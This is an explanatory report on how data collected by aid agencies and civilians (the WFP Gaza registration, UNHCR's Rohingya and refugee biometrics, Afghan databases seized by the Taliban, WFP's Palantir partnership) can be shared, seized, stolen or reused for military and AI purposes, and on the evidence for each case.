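# Reuse of humanitarian and civilian data in military AI

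## What civilian data is, and what military AI can do with it

Reuse of humanitarian and civilian data in military artificial intelligence (AI) means that armed forces or security agencies take information that others collected for aid, health care, commerce or research, and put it into software used to monitor, score or target people. The information can be as personal as a fingerprint or as general as a map of houses. They obtain it by agreement, purchase, seizure or theft, and some of it is publicly available online. Data-protection law and the law of armed conflict limit this reuse, with exceptions, and aid agencies have their own rules.

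### A family registers for food

In 2025, families in Gaza could register on a phone for food or cash from the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food-aid agency. Registration required an ID number. According to *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), an open letter from the digital-rights group Access Now and its allies, applicants also had to give their names, dates of birth, phone number and marital status, their relatives' names and ID numbers, and any pregnancies or disabilities. They had to say where they were living or sheltering, how many times they had moved since 7 October 2023, and when they had last moved.

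Each of these fields has an ordinary use. Names, birth dates, phone numbers and ID numbers let staff confirm that the person collecting food is the one on the list and that nobody is listed twice, so WFP's *Targeting and Registration in Emergency Contexts* (2025) tells country offices to collect ID numbers for every member of a household. CARE's *Recipient registration*, a page from the aid group's emergency handbook, explains that relatives' ages and sex matter because some programmes are open only to particular groups. A phone number may also serve as an account number. WFP's *Enrolling Beneficiaries*, part of a software manual, tells staff to enter a bank account or mobile-money number for people who receive cash. Information about pregnancy and disability helps the agency decide whom to help first when there is too little for everyone. Distributors also need to know where the family is.

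In Gaza that last field kept changing, so WFP let families edit their own entries, and the platform automatically passed each change to WFP's distribution partners. By September 2025, WFP counted 1.95 million people registered this way, and 1.2 million of them had updated their data at least once. The other 750,000 may have had nothing to change, or may have moved without reporting it, so some of the locations in the file were probably out of date. An outdated location means a wasted trip for a food distributor, but it could do much more harm if somebody used the file to choose what to bomb.

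Elsewhere WFP keeps such records in SCOPE, its platform for managing the people it assists. WFP's *Preparing Master Data* lists nearly thirty fields that country offices can switch on, including body mass index, malnutrition, breastfeeding, mental disability, orphanhood and place of origin. Offices are supposed to use only the fields their programme needs, and a household's "name" can be an arbitrary number. SCOPE can also hold biometrics (body measurements used to recognise a person), which for WFP means photos, fingerprints and iris scans. Remote registration usually doesn't include them, but WFP's guidance describes biometric registration as often indispensable in conflicts where people keep moving and documents get lost.

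Under WFP's *Registering Households Online*, a household can name someone outside it to collect its aid, and staff record that person's details and biometrics too. The finished record shows who lives with whom, who collects aid for whom, what their state ID numbers are, and where they were on a given date. An intelligence service building a file on the same family would want much of this.

WFP still has strong reasons to collect this data. Remote registration spared people in Gaza long queues and dangerous crowds, and WFP says it cut the cost per household from $12 to 50 cents, saving $9.4 million. Access Now objects that a starving family has no real choice about handing over the data. Both points can be true, but neither establishes whether WFP needed every field of data it collected.

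Aid workers call the choice of who gets help "targeting". From here on the word has only its military sense.

### Other kinds of civilian data

Registration data is the information people give an aid agency to receive help. Agencies also hold files on their own workers. The staff privacy notice of UNHCR (2026), the UN refugee agency, covers national and international staff, volunteers, contractors and interns, as well as job applicants and people who left long ago. A staff list is much shorter than a register of two million people, but it names people whose work may take them across front lines.

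Health records contain dated diagnoses and treatments, so a clinic's register can show who came in with a gunshot wound on the night of a battle.

Phone location data comes from network operators and apps. Operators log the time of each call, the numbers involved and the mast that carried it in call detail records. Apps collect phones' positions from satellite signals, and data brokers sell them to buyers that can include governments. Data on sale in the open market is called commercially available information. WFP's guidance also suggests using phone data, where available, to find areas of acute need.

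Population and building maps contain no names. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, WFP overlaid the hardest-hit areas with figures from WorldPop, a research project that estimates how many people live in each square of a grid, and sent food there first. Civilian data also includes large public collections of images and text, such as satellite pictures, photographs, social-media posts and translated documents, most of which were not assembled with war in mind.

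Lawyers distinguish personal data, which concerns an identifiable person, from aggregate data, such as a count of people per district. Data-protection law mostly governs personal data. But aggregate data can also identify people, since a count for a small enough area or minority can lead soldiers to the people counted. Maria Haas, who researches data protection at Maastricht University, argues on similar grounds that agencies should assess the risks of data even after anonymising or aggregating it.

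### Five military uses

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect and assist victims of armed conflict. Its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists weapons, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis as military uses of AI. Civilian records matter most to AI decision-support systems, which analyse data to help people decide, for instance, whom or what to attack. These systems leave the choice to a person, unlike autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once switched on. However, the ICRC warns that people rely too heavily on what decision-support systems tell them.

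Much of this software uses machine learning. The programmer supplies examples, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples, so the programmer doesn't have to know the rules and write them by hand. According to Haas, developers frame a problem, select data, train the model, test it on separate data and then put it to use. Some models stay fixed after training, while others keep adjusting as new data arrives. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In every case the data, in the ICRC's words, "ultimately define the way the systems function".

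An army can use civilian data in five ways, one of which is machine learning. The examples below illustrate these uses and do not report particular events.

1. **Looking a person up.** A soldier at a checkpoint scans a traveller's iris, and software searches a register of earlier scans for a match.
2. **Feeding a score.** Software raises a man's rating as a suspected fighter because his phone was often near the phone of a known one.
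3. **Training a model.** Engineers show a model thousands of satellite pictures on which volunteers have traced the buildings, until it can find buildings in pictures that nobody has traced.
4. **Supplying a map layer.** A planner puts a population grid over a city map to estimate how many people live around a target.
5. **Marking what must not be attacked.** An aid group sends in the coordinates of its clinic, and officers enter them on a no-strike list, the military's list of places that may not be attacked unless they lose their protection.

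These uses differ in what data they need and in how far anyone can undo them. A lookup works only if the register holds the right person's record, so deleting every copy of that record ends it. A score needs several datasets and a way to decide which entries concern the same person, and this matching introduces errors that none of the datasets had by itself. Training uses a record alongside millions of others. The resulting model may not be used to look for the family in Gaza, but deleting the family's file afterwards does not remove what the model learned from it. Map layers need no names, so rules written to protect personal data may not cover them.

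Marking protected places is the one use that the civilians concerned usually want, so a flat ban on giving civilian data to armed forces would do harm too. But the coordinates that put a clinic on a no-strike list would also show an attacker where to find it. The ICRC does not reject decision-support systems outright. In a submission to the United Nations, it wrote that they may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm if people design and use them well, and only to support human judgement.

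In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons law, calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until new international rules exist. The group wants those rules to recognise people's right to refuse the use of their personal data for that purpose. Reports from war zones indicate that armed forces are already building AI into more of their decision-making, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark.

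### Purpose and the humanitarian principles

Purpose limitation is the rule that personal data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. Aid agencies write this rule into their policies. WFP's data-protection principles include a "specified and legitimate purpose", and the local organisations that hand out its food may use beneficiaries' data only for the activities in their agreement, unless WFP consents in writing to another use. Lawyers call any use beyond the original purpose further processing. Some of it is harmless, as when an agency registers everyone in a district and later uses the list to find the neediest households.

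Function creep is the gradual spread of a system or dataset to uses it was not set up for. No single step may look alarming. An agency might add fingerprints to its records to stop people from claiming aid twice, then let a second agency check against them, then agree when a government asks to do the same.

Aid agencies have a reason beyond privacy to resist military reuse of their data. Their work rests on four principles. Humanity means aiming to relieve suffering wherever it is found, and impartiality means helping according to need alone. Neutrality means not taking sides in the fighting, and independence means keeping decisions about aid free of anyone's political, military or commercial aims. These principles also help agencies operate. Armed groups let aid convoys through, and frightened people come forward, partly because they believe the agency is not working for the enemy.

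If data that people gave to receive food helps one party to the conflict, the agency has in effect helped that side, whatever it intended. According to Haas, one source of this risk is partnerships with firms such as Palantir or commercial satellite companies, which may also have clients outside the aid sector. Humanitarian data could then serve military or surveillance purposes, and even the suspicion of such use damages an agency's claim to neutrality. Relying on data that outsiders control also weakens an agency's independence.

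In *Lost in digital translation?* (2024), Pierrick Devidal, a policy adviser at the ICRC, accepts that digital tools have made aid faster and cheaper, but argues that the gains go mostly to the agencies and their partners while the people who supply the data carry most of the risk. Gaza only partly supports this argument. WFP saved money there, but families also got their food sooner and with less danger. Devidal's claim about risk is stronger, since a leaked location endangers the family far more than the agency.

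### The United States census, 1942 and 1943

Militaries used civilian data before AI. In 1942 the United States Army removed more than 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and confined them in camps. The Census Bureau helped by tabulating, from the 1940 census, how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. These aggregate figures contained no names, but the army could tell from them where to look.

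The Census Bureau later released names as well, after a wartime statute of March 1942 suspended the confidentiality of census answers. In August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked for a list of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the bureau gave the names and addresses to the Secret Service within about a week. The bureau had denied releasing names for decades when the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer published the evidence from government archives in 2007, in *Census Confidentiality under the Second War Powers Act*.

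People answered the 1940 census under a promise of secrecy, which the legislature later withdrew. Clerks could then process the records with only punched-card machines. AI mostly adds scale, since software can search, link and score millions of records in the time those clerks needed for one city.

### Documented, reported and feared

This report uses three labels to show how well claims about reuse are supported. A transfer or use is *documented* if one of the parties has acknowledged it, or if a contract, court filing, official record or technical paper shows it. It is *reported* if journalists or researchers describe it from sources that outsiders cannot check. It is *feared* if someone argues that it could happen but can point to no known instance. The labels do not measure how serious the harm would be. They can also change; for example, the handover of names in Washington became documented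 sixty-four years after it took place.

In May 2026 attackers broke into the Gaza registration system and exposed the records of some 600,000 households. The breach is documented, because WFP told the people affected. Use of the stolen records by an army is feared but not documented. Access Now calls them "exactly the kind of information that fuels the targeting of civilians", which is a judgement about the type of data, not evidence of who now has it. WFP has said that it knows of no misuse. But The New Humanitarian, a news outlet that covers the aid sector, reported that more than two weeks after the attack WFP had not yet assessed the risk to people in Gaza, so its statement is weak evidence that the records have not been misused.

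## How records about people in crises are shared, seized or stolen

A government or an army can get records about people in crises without a break-in if an aid agency shares them under a signed agreement, or if the officials who kept them flee and leave them behind. Agreements are documented, so outsiders know most about the transfers that agencies chose to make.

### The Rohingya register

Persecution in Myanmar drove more than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people, into Bangladesh from 2016 onwards. In November 2017 the two governments agreed on a procedure for sending them back, in which Bangladesh would submit lists of refugees and Myanmar would decide whom to accept. The lists needed details about families and home villages that Bangladesh had not collected in its own registration. UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018, and they began registering refugees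 jointly that June.

Staff took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, and recorded each family's place of origin and its relatives abroad. UNHCR shared much of this with the Bangladeshi government, which gave everyone over twelve an identity card called a Smart Card. Refugees needed the card for food, health care and other services. Bangladesh also used the data for the lists of refugees it sent to Myanmar. By early 2021 it had sent at least 830,000 names, with biometrics and other details, and Myanmar had cleared about 42,000 people for return. UNHCR says it had no part in drawing up the lists, but it has confirmed that from 2019 their contents came from the joint registration. Bangladesh sent the biometrics in analog form, for example as images of thumbprints, which are harder to search than digital records until somebody scans them.

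The transfer is therefore documented, but UNHCR and its critics disagree about what the refugees knew. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 Rohingya refugees between September 2020 and March 2021. It also spoke to 20 aid workers, lawyers, activists and others who had observed or taken part in the registration, and put its findings to UNHCR. Of the 24 refugees, 23 said that staff had told them to register for a Smart Card to get aid and had not asked them about sharing their data with Myanmar. Three of them said they were told only after giving their data that it might be used for repatriation. The one man who was asked said he agreed because he thought he would not get the card if he refused.

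Another man found out from his receipt that an officer had, without asking him, marked "yes" in a box for sharing his data with Myanmar. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

UNHCR replied in June 2021 that staff had asked every family "separately and expressly", in their own language, whether their data could be shared with Myanmar. It said staff confirmed each answer at least twice before taking a signature, and that families who refused got the same aid as everyone else. The refugees told Human Rights Watch that they had signed nothing and had only answered questions from an officer who typed into a computer. UNHCR said the vast majority consented but did not say how many refused.

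Twenty-four interviews can't establish what staff said to hundreds of thousands of people. Twenty-one of the people interviewed were also on the lists of people Myanmar had cleared, so they had more reason than most to feel deceived. The receipt is better evidence. UNHCR is right that the form treated Myanmar as a separate question, because that question had its own box, but an officer could fill it in without asking, and most refugees would not have been able to tell.

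In September 2018, a UNHCR registration officer told listeners to a Rohingya radio show that the Smart Card had no association with repatriation. The officer said that Bangladesh would tell Myanmar who people were and which village they came from, but did not say that this would help Myanmar decide who could return. Two months later, after refugees protested against the registration, a UNHCR official told Reuters that it was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR says that Reuters quoted the official selectively, but has conceded that a fuller explanation might have helped some refugees.

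Even a clear question would have been a problem, because staff asked it while people were registering for food and medicine. In its handbook on repatriation, UNHCR warns against linking registration directly with registration for return, since refugees may conclude that they will get food only if they agree to go home. UNHCR answers that this rule applies to signing up to return, not to checking who is eligible. The distinction is real, but a family in a registration centre could easily miss it. UNHCR also skipped the full data protection impact assessment its own policy required and did several smaller risk assessments instead. In these, it does not seem to have considered that Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back to Myanmar in the 1970s and again in the 1990s.

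UNHCR had a serious reason to collect the data. Most Rohingya have no papers to prove that they come from Myanmar, and without a record of where they lived, they may never be able to claim their right to return. That is a good reason to make such a record and keep it safe, but a weaker one for letting Myanmar have it while UNHCR itself considered return unsafe.

All 21 refugees on the cleared lists went into hiding in other camps. One said that Bangladeshi security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut if the family did not leave. But as of mid-2021, Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return, and UNHCR said it had found no harm from the data sharing in its monitoring.

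There are fears that Myanmar's army could use the lists. One refugee said his name was on a Myanmar government list of suspected members of a Rohingya armed group, and he suspected Myanmar had cleared him for return in order to arrest him. Human Rights Watch did not report that the army had used the lists to find anybody. But when the army seized power in February 2021, it also gained control of whatever the previous government had received.

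### Refugees who never reach the United States

UNHCR also sends biometrics to the United States, and each year it refers tens of thousands of refugees for resettlement there. In January 2019 it agreed to share their fingerprints, iris scans and face images with US Citizenship and Immigration Services, a branch of the Department of Homeland Security. Nextgov's *DHS is Collecting Biometrics on Thousands of Refugees Who Will Never Enter* (2019) quotes at length from the privacy assessment in which officials set out the terms.

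The stated purpose of UNHCR's use of biometrics is to stop anyone from taking a refugee's place during a process that can last years and cross several countries. *UNHCR and Biometrics*, an academic chapter, links this use to a wider practice in which states check people long before they reach a border.

Officials wrote that when a refugee drops out of the process, the department may "continue to hold biometrics on individuals it may not encounter". This could apply to most of the people referred. In 2018, the year before the agreement, the immigration service reviewed nearly 85,000 cases, rejected 33,485 and closed another 30,438 for reasons it did not specify, so about three out of four cases did not end in admission to the United States.

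The records go into IDENT, a Homeland Security database that already held biometrics on more than 250 million people. The department shares IDENT with agencies that work on national security and counterterrorism, including the Defense Department. Under the assessment, such an agency can see a refugee's biometric and biographic data if it shows a "mission-related need" and Homeland Security has found "derogatory information" about that person. These conditions bar the Defense Department from browsing the refugee records freely, but officials did not define either one, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection they give. Nextgov does not report a case in which the Defense Department used this access.

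The immigration service does not ask refugees for consent itself and relies on UNHCR to tell them that it may share their data. Refugees hoping to resettle in the United States are unlikely to refuse a fingerprint scan. Amos Toh, an AI researcher at Human Rights Watch, told Nextgov that language barriers and the "enormous power disparities" between agencies and refugees make informed consent difficult.

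### What the Taliban captured in 2021

The US Defense Department had been building its own biometric collection in Afghanistan since 2004. When the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, they captured some of the equipment used for it and offices that held the Afghan government's records.

These were military and government systems, not aid databases. Bajak (2021) noted in *U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban* that UN agencies had also collected Afghans' biometrics for food distribution and refugee tracking, but he did not report that the Taliban had obtained them. The Afghan case still matters here because the systems held data on large numbers of civilians and a government with hostile aims took them over.

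Some of those civilians were in the databases because of function creep. The US military's database was meant for people who might pose a security risk, but it also included Afghans who applied for work on American bases or had jobs on US-funded projects. The journalist Annie Jacobsen has written that the Pentagon eventually aimed to enrol 80 percent of the population. The Afghan government's database was started to keep Taliban members out of the army and police, but it grew to 8.5 million records, including those of ordinary civilians.

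Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, describes each of six systems. The table combines its account with Bajak's.

| System | Contents | Evidence on Taliban access |
|---|---|---|
| US military biometric database and its handheld scanners | Iris scans, fingerprints and photographs of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | The Taliban reportedly captured some scanners, each able to store several thousand profiles |
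| Afghan biometric database | 8.5 million records on recruits, suspects and civilians | A Pentagon engineer told Bajak that it was wiped; Human Rights Watch calls Taliban access unknown |
| Army and police payroll | More than 40 fields on over 700,000 people, with relatives' names | Accounts conflict |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, home addresses and cars | Judges believe that the Taliban have it |
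| Intelligence agency payroll | Similar details on its staff | A former official said the Taliban seized the equipment; Human Rights Watch could not verify access |
| National identity system | Biometrics of about 9 million people; fields for religion, ethnicity and occupation | Bajak lists it among the data left behind |

The Intercept reported the capture of the scanners within days, citing one special-operations official and three former military personnel. The scanners, called Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment (HIIDE), read irises and fingerprints. They can query a central database, but they also store profiles in their own memory. Two US military officers told Human Rights Watch that these profiles showed which American agency a person worked for.

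The most direct account of the Taliban using a scanner comes from a former military commander. He told Human Rights Watch that Taliban forces stormed his house in early November 2021, held him for 12 days, and scanned his irises and fingerprints with a HIIDE, which he recognised from his own training. They said they would kill him if the scan confirmed he had been in the military, but they found no match and let him go. A former commander should have been in the Afghan forces' biometric database, so the failed search suggests that his captors could not access it. An MIT Technology Review investigation, summarised in Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases*, similarly found that the captured devices gave only limited access because most of the data was stored on secure remote servers.

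Nawazuddin Haqqani, a Taliban brigade commander, reportedly told Zenger News in August 2021 that his unit was using American scanners to tap into the Interior Ministry's systems and other national systems, and was gathering data on journalists and human rights workers. An admission by one of the parties would make the use "documented" under this report's labels, but Haqqani had a reason to exaggerate, since the threat frightens people whether or not the scanners work. The Taliban did not answer Human Rights Watch's questions about which systems they could use.

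The payroll systems could do more damage than the scanners because they list whole families. The army and police system also holds the names and addresses of two people who vouched for each recruit. An unnamed former official told a journalist that the Taliban had access to this system, but a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch the opposite. He said ministry technicians and a senior employee of the contractor, who had worked with the system, told him that staff lost access a week before Kabul fell. They believed the US government had taken the servers out of the country.

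All six judges interviewed by Human Rights Watch thought the Taliban were using the Supreme Court's payroll to hunt for judges. One had already fled when Taliban members came to her home, and they then went to her mother's house. The judge said that only the court's system contained that address. A neighbour could also have known it, so her account supports the judges' suspicion but doesn't prove it.

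The Taliban had the machines but also needed people who could run them. A person familiar with one system said the Taliban had detained two senior employees of the company that maintained it, to force the company to keep supporting it. The company refused. A contractor who had worked on the army and police payroll told Bajak that he and his colleagues received phone calls summoning them to the Defense Ministry. He went into hiding.

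Thompson, in *A cautionary tale on mass data collection, from Afghanistan*, states more firmly than Human Rights Watch that the Taliban gained access to databases of personal information, citing confirmation from sources with direct knowledge of the projects. This is believable for records held in government offices, because the Taliban took over those offices. But access doesn't show what they did with the data. Human Rights Watch documented the killing or enforced disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces between 15 August and 31 October 2021, and it did not trace those cases to a database. The Taliban could also have found the victims through informers, neighbours or paper lists.

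Many Afghans had foreseen the danger. A former deputy commander in the armed forces registered in the national identity system as a farmer, and five of the judges kept their profession out of it. Their false answers protected them but also made the system less useful for its civilian purposes.

### Two thefts in 2026

WFP dates the attack on its Gaza registration application to 14 May 2026. It told the people affected on Telegram on 31 May and confirmed the breach to journalists on 2 June. Outsiders had accessed names, ID numbers, phone numbers and locations. The breach affected 600,000 households, probably most of the register. At three or four people per household, that is about two million people, and more than two million had signed up. Goldberg and Loy wrote in The New Humanitarian that it may be the largest known breach of aid recipients' data. For comparison, a 2022 attack on the ICRC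 exposed data on 515,000 people.

An anonymous whistleblower told Goldberg and Loy that an outside expert had warned WFP about weaknesses in the application two days before the breach. The Palestine office passed the warning to headquarters in Rome, where the security team said it had dealt with the problem, and attackers got in the same day. The whistleblower also said that WFP had done no risk assessment by 31 May. WFP would not discuss the timeline beyond the date of the attack, so these claims are unconfirmed. A 2022 audit makes them more plausible, as it found that WFP's Palestine operation had neither assessed nor reduced the risks of collecting personal data, because it lacked the technical capacity.

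WFP said that the breach did not affect SCOPE, its larger register. Antoniuk reports in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that WFP has not publicly identified the attackers or explained how they got in, and that it was unclear whether any of the data had leaked. Nobody claimed responsibility. In mid-June Access Now and its allies called for independent investigations and asked security companies to help. Journalists who mentioned the attack in December, almost seven months after it happened, still named no culprit.

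On 4 December 2026, UNHCR said that attackers had broken into its Integrated Refugee Health Information System, a web platform that staff use to track refugees' health and nutrition. Greig (2026) reports in *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach* that the attack exposed personal information about 660,000 people in eleven countries, including sensitive health information about 140,000 of them. The other exposed data included names, email addresses and employment details. UNHCR says that many of those affected are refugees, which implies that others are not, and they may include health workers.

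Bangladesh is one of the eleven countries, so the attackers may have obtained data about some of the Rohingya whose details went to Myanmar. The list also includes South Sudan, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups could be interested in records of who was treated and for what.

UNHCR has not said when the attack happened. It does not yet know who carried out the attack or why, according to the statement quoted in *UN refugee agency pleads with hackers not to release health data* (Cluley, 2026). The agency has taken the platform offline and fixed the weakness.

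Neither theft is evidence of military use. Criminals steal personal data to commit fraud, to sell it or to blackmail its owners, and health records are especially useful for blackmail. WFP was evidently concerned about fraud when it warned people in Gaza to beware of anyone who posed as its staff and asked for information or payments. The attackers' silence doesn't show who they were, because neither an intelligence service nor a criminal still looking for a buyer would announce a theft. A forensic report that traced the intrusion to a state would make a military motive more likely. Documenting military use would require evidence that an army had the records, or information that could only have come from them.

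### Control ends with the copy

Katja Lindskov Jacobsen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, has traced biometric data through counterterrorism and aid work in Afghanistan and Somalia. In *Biometric data flows and unintended consequences of counterterrorism*, Jacobsen writes that such data moves on through "data-sharing agreements or unplanned access". The agency that collected the data consents only to the first, but both give someone else a copy, and the agency can then no longer decide in practice what the data is used for.

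An agreement binds only those who signed it, and only as long as they choose to keep it. UNHCR's agreement with Bangladesh did not bind the generals who later took over Myanmar. UNHCR could not show Human Rights Watch the text without Bangladesh's permission. In the American case, Homeland Security decides when the Defense Department may look at a refugee's file. When the Afghan government fell, the Taliban took over its data systems along with the ministries that ran them. The data could then be used for a new purpose without anyone breaking a promise or cracking a password.

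Protective measures had a better chance of working when people took them before others obtained the records. If the Pentagon's engineer is right, wiping the Afghan biometric database kept 8.5 million records from the Taliban. The German company that supplied voter verification for Afghanistan's 2019 election had kept the biometric records itself, so whoever held Kabul could not get them. UNHCR could have withheld the Rohingya data until the refugees could return safely. After the theft from its health system, it could only appeal to whoever had the records not to share them or use them to cause further harm.

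## Aid run on the software and sites of military contractors

An aid agency can also bring data within an army's reach without giving anyone a copy, by storing it in software from a company that works for that army or by handing out food where soldiers or armed contractors are present. The company's engineers may be able to open files while they fix a fault, and the contract may let the company use what it learns from one customer's data in products for another. At a shared site, a party to the conflict may see data as staff collect or discuss it. Because the agency never decides to give a military anything, outsiders may find no agreement or leak to examine.

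### WFP and Palantir

Palantir is an American data-analytics company, founded in 2003 with early money from the CIA's venture fund. Its biggest customers are the US military, intelligence agencies and immigration enforcement, and in January 2024 it formed a strategic partnership with Israel's defence ministry, according to the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from a coalition of campaign groups.

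Palantir began working for WFP in 2017 with a pilot that supported Optimus. This WFP tool compares foods by nutritional value, source, delivery time and cost so that planners can find a cheaper food basket that is just as nourishing. WFP says Optimus helped cut the cost of a food basket in Iraq by more than 10 percent through small changes, such as replacing one commodity with a similar one.

In February 2019 the two organisations announced a five-year partnership worth $45 million, according to Domaining Africa's *New UN deal with data mining firm Palantir raises privacy concerns*. The campaigners describe it as pro bono, which would mean most of the $45 million was the value of what Palantir donated. In the UN's procurement records, they also found $2.5 million in contracts for related support between 2017 and 2024.

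Through the partnership, WFP got Foundry, Palantir's software for combining data from separate systems, and built a platform on it called DOTS. WFP's job advertisement *DOTS (Foundry) Product Manager* (2023) placed DOTS "at the center" of the technology division's data systems. The manager would plan work with Palantir's engineers, who were still helping to develop the platform four years into the partnership.

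### What DOTS takes in

DOTS combines warehouse and shipping records that were once kept in separate systems. Foundry links them in what its users call an ontology, a model in which each shipment or warehouse is a single object with all its records attached. A module called Control Tower shows shipments in real time. When a field officer solves a logistics problem in DOTS, the platform also stores the decision for others to learn from, according to Freethink's *Ending world hunger*, an article made in partnership with Palantir. The Global Digital Justice Forum lists more of what the systems cover, including each delivery's route, the obstacles on it, who transports the food, which partner distributes it, and who receives it and where.

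In 2019 Enrica Porcari, then WFP's chief information officer, said that this data would include records of distributions but not personally identifiable data, Domaining Africa reports. Jean-Martin Bauer, WFP's director of food security and nutrition analysis, later made a broader claim at a session of the UN Committee on World Food Security, saying "there's no beneficiary information transiting through that software".

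Bauer's statement does not fit easily with other accounts. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* lists data on partners, suppliers, transporters and, in aggregate form, beneficiaries. In June 2026 the campaign group Tech for Bad found that WFP's reporting lists DOTS among the applications used with SCOPE, its beneficiary register, for "data reconciliation". This means checking whether two sets of records match, such as food sent and food handed out. Staff can do that with totals or code numbers, so the listing does not prove that names pass through Palantir's software. WFP may well keep names out of DOTS, but the system probably holds some information about the people WFP feeds.

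WFP also said in 2019 that Palantir would have no access to its data, and that WFP would keep full control of the data, the analysis and any derivative work. Dozens of digital-rights groups and researchers answered in Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re: Palantir Agreement* (2019) that WFP had not explained what "control" meant in law, or whether it covered models and the inferences they produce. If engineers learned from WFP's records how to predict which lorries get through on a contested road, Palantir could still use that method after deleting every file.

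A legal audit in 2020 reportedly flagged a clause allowing Palantir to "utilise data for performance improvement". That could mean anything from making WFP's own searches faster to training a product for other customers. WFP has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much the clause permits.

### How supply data can reveal where people are

Food deliveries are roughly proportional to the number of people who eat the food. Suppose a ration is half a kilogram per person per day and a depot hands out 30 tonnes in 30 days. The depot is then feeding 30,000 ÷ (0.5 × 30), or 2,000, people. If its deliveries fall to 15 tonnes the next month, and 15 tonnes go for the first time to a valley 40 kilometres away, about 1,000 people have probably moved there. If nearly everyone at the depot belonged to one minority, an analyst can locate part of that minority without seeing any names,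 much as the US Army did with census counts in 1942.

Datasets that reveal little separately can identify people once somebody merges them, which Responsible Data calls the mosaic effect. A delivery total for a hamlet might be harmless until an analyst combines it with phone locations or a satellite picture of the tents. In *Palantir and the UN's World Food Programme are partnering*, Privacy International warns that people would be easy to re-identify from the kinds of data WFP handles and that such data could reveal population movements.

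Supply data is still an imprecise measure of how many people live in a camp. A ration cut looks like people leaving, and stolen food makes a camp look bigger than it is. An army with drones overhead would learn little from supply data about a large camp, though it could learn more about remote places it seldom watches.

Records of routes and obstacles may be more useful to an army than headcounts, because they show which roads a population's food depends on. The Global Digital Justice Forum fears that WFP's supply data could help someone restrict civilians' access to food. It concedes that there is no proof that this has happened, although the partnership itself is documented.

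### Speed, scale and savings

One practical reason WFP wanted Foundry was that its older systems did not exchange data, which caused delays that matter in an emergency. According to the United Nations' *WFP Streamlined Data Ecosystem*, a logistics officer in Malawi could lose up to a full day to a task that drew on several systems.

The best evidence of speed and scale comes from the pandemic. When borders closed and airlines stopped flying, WFP carried medical and humanitarian cargo for itself and other organisations. Those organisations used Control Tower to request transport and track their deliveries. Matak, in *WFP and Palantir partner to tackle Covid-19 and world hunger*, credits Palantir's software with directly helping WFP deliver more than 148,000 cubic metres of cargo to 173 countries on behalf of 72 organisations. This is WFP's own account and does not compare the software with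 alternatives, but tracking so many shipments by spreadsheet would have been slower.

The savings are large but harder to credit to Palantir. *UN World Food Programme*, an operations-research paper, estimates them at more than $150 million, enough to support two million people for a year. It attributes them to a decade of investment in planning and describes DOTS as one of three tools. Matak writes that organisations like Palantir helped WFP save enough to feed an additional two million people for a year. This looks like the same saving, credited partly to Palantir.

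In South Sudan, WFP saved more than $100 million by redesigning the supply network, making better use of rivers and relying less on airdrops, according to *Towards Zero Hunger with Analytics* from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. INFORMS credits the savings to the whole approach. Combining data evidently saves money, but nobody has shown how much of the saving depended on this supplier.

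When the partnership began, Robert Kirkpatrick, who led the UN's data-innovation initiative, Global Pulse, argued that people should weigh the misuse of data against its "missed use", the harm that follows when nobody uses data that could have helped (Cheney, 2019, *For humanitarian orgs, a fine line between data misuse and missed use*). He had a point, since hungry people also suffer when an agency is slow, but an agency can avoid missed use without hiring a military contractor.

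Cheney's article gives the example of Zenysis, a company that works with governments on health and development. It combined datasets for Ethiopia's health ministry to find the districts where a measles campaign should include older children. Its founder, Jonathan Stambolis, said this saved an estimated $30 million. He was selling an alternative, so the figure deserves some caution. But he had previously led international partnerships at Palantir, and he advised aid organisations to choose partners "whose values and business models are aligned with their humanitarian mission".

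### The leaked audit and the renewal

In August 2025 WFP's inspector general completed an internal audit of the partnership. The journalist Jessica Le Masurier reported its contents on 7 August 2026 for France 24 and PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. The auditors rated the failures in privacy and risk management "high priority". They found that privacy concerns from inside and outside WFP "have not been adequately addressed" since the partnership began, and that WFP had no "clearly defined exit strategy".

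Those quotations come from a leaked document, but they are consistent with what WFP's auditors had already published about its technology suppliers in May 2024. The auditors found significant progress since a critical audit in 2019, but WFP still had no comprehensive framework for managing third-party risks. Its lawyers reviewed the security and confidentiality terms of contracts only "when requested".

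WFP nevertheless continued with Palantir, reportedly for another five years. The Global Digital Justice Forum dates the renewal to July 2026, which is probably too early. Tech for Bad's petition *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026), launched on 11 August, cites Le Masurier's report that the two sides were still finalising the contract and would sign it that month. On 10 August, Kimery's *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (2026) also described WFP as preparing to renew.

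By mid-October the Association for Progressive Communications, a member of the Forum, had written in *Drop Palantir* (2026) that WFP had "since reportedly renewed". August is therefore the better date, and July may be when WFP made its decision.

The new term could bring in more data than the old one, because WFP is preparing to lead a reform of supply chains across the UN. Privacy International cites a warning from Tech for Bad that data from organisations working with WFP may already be in Foundry without their informed consent. A small local charity that delivers food for WFP has little chance of negotiating over the software.

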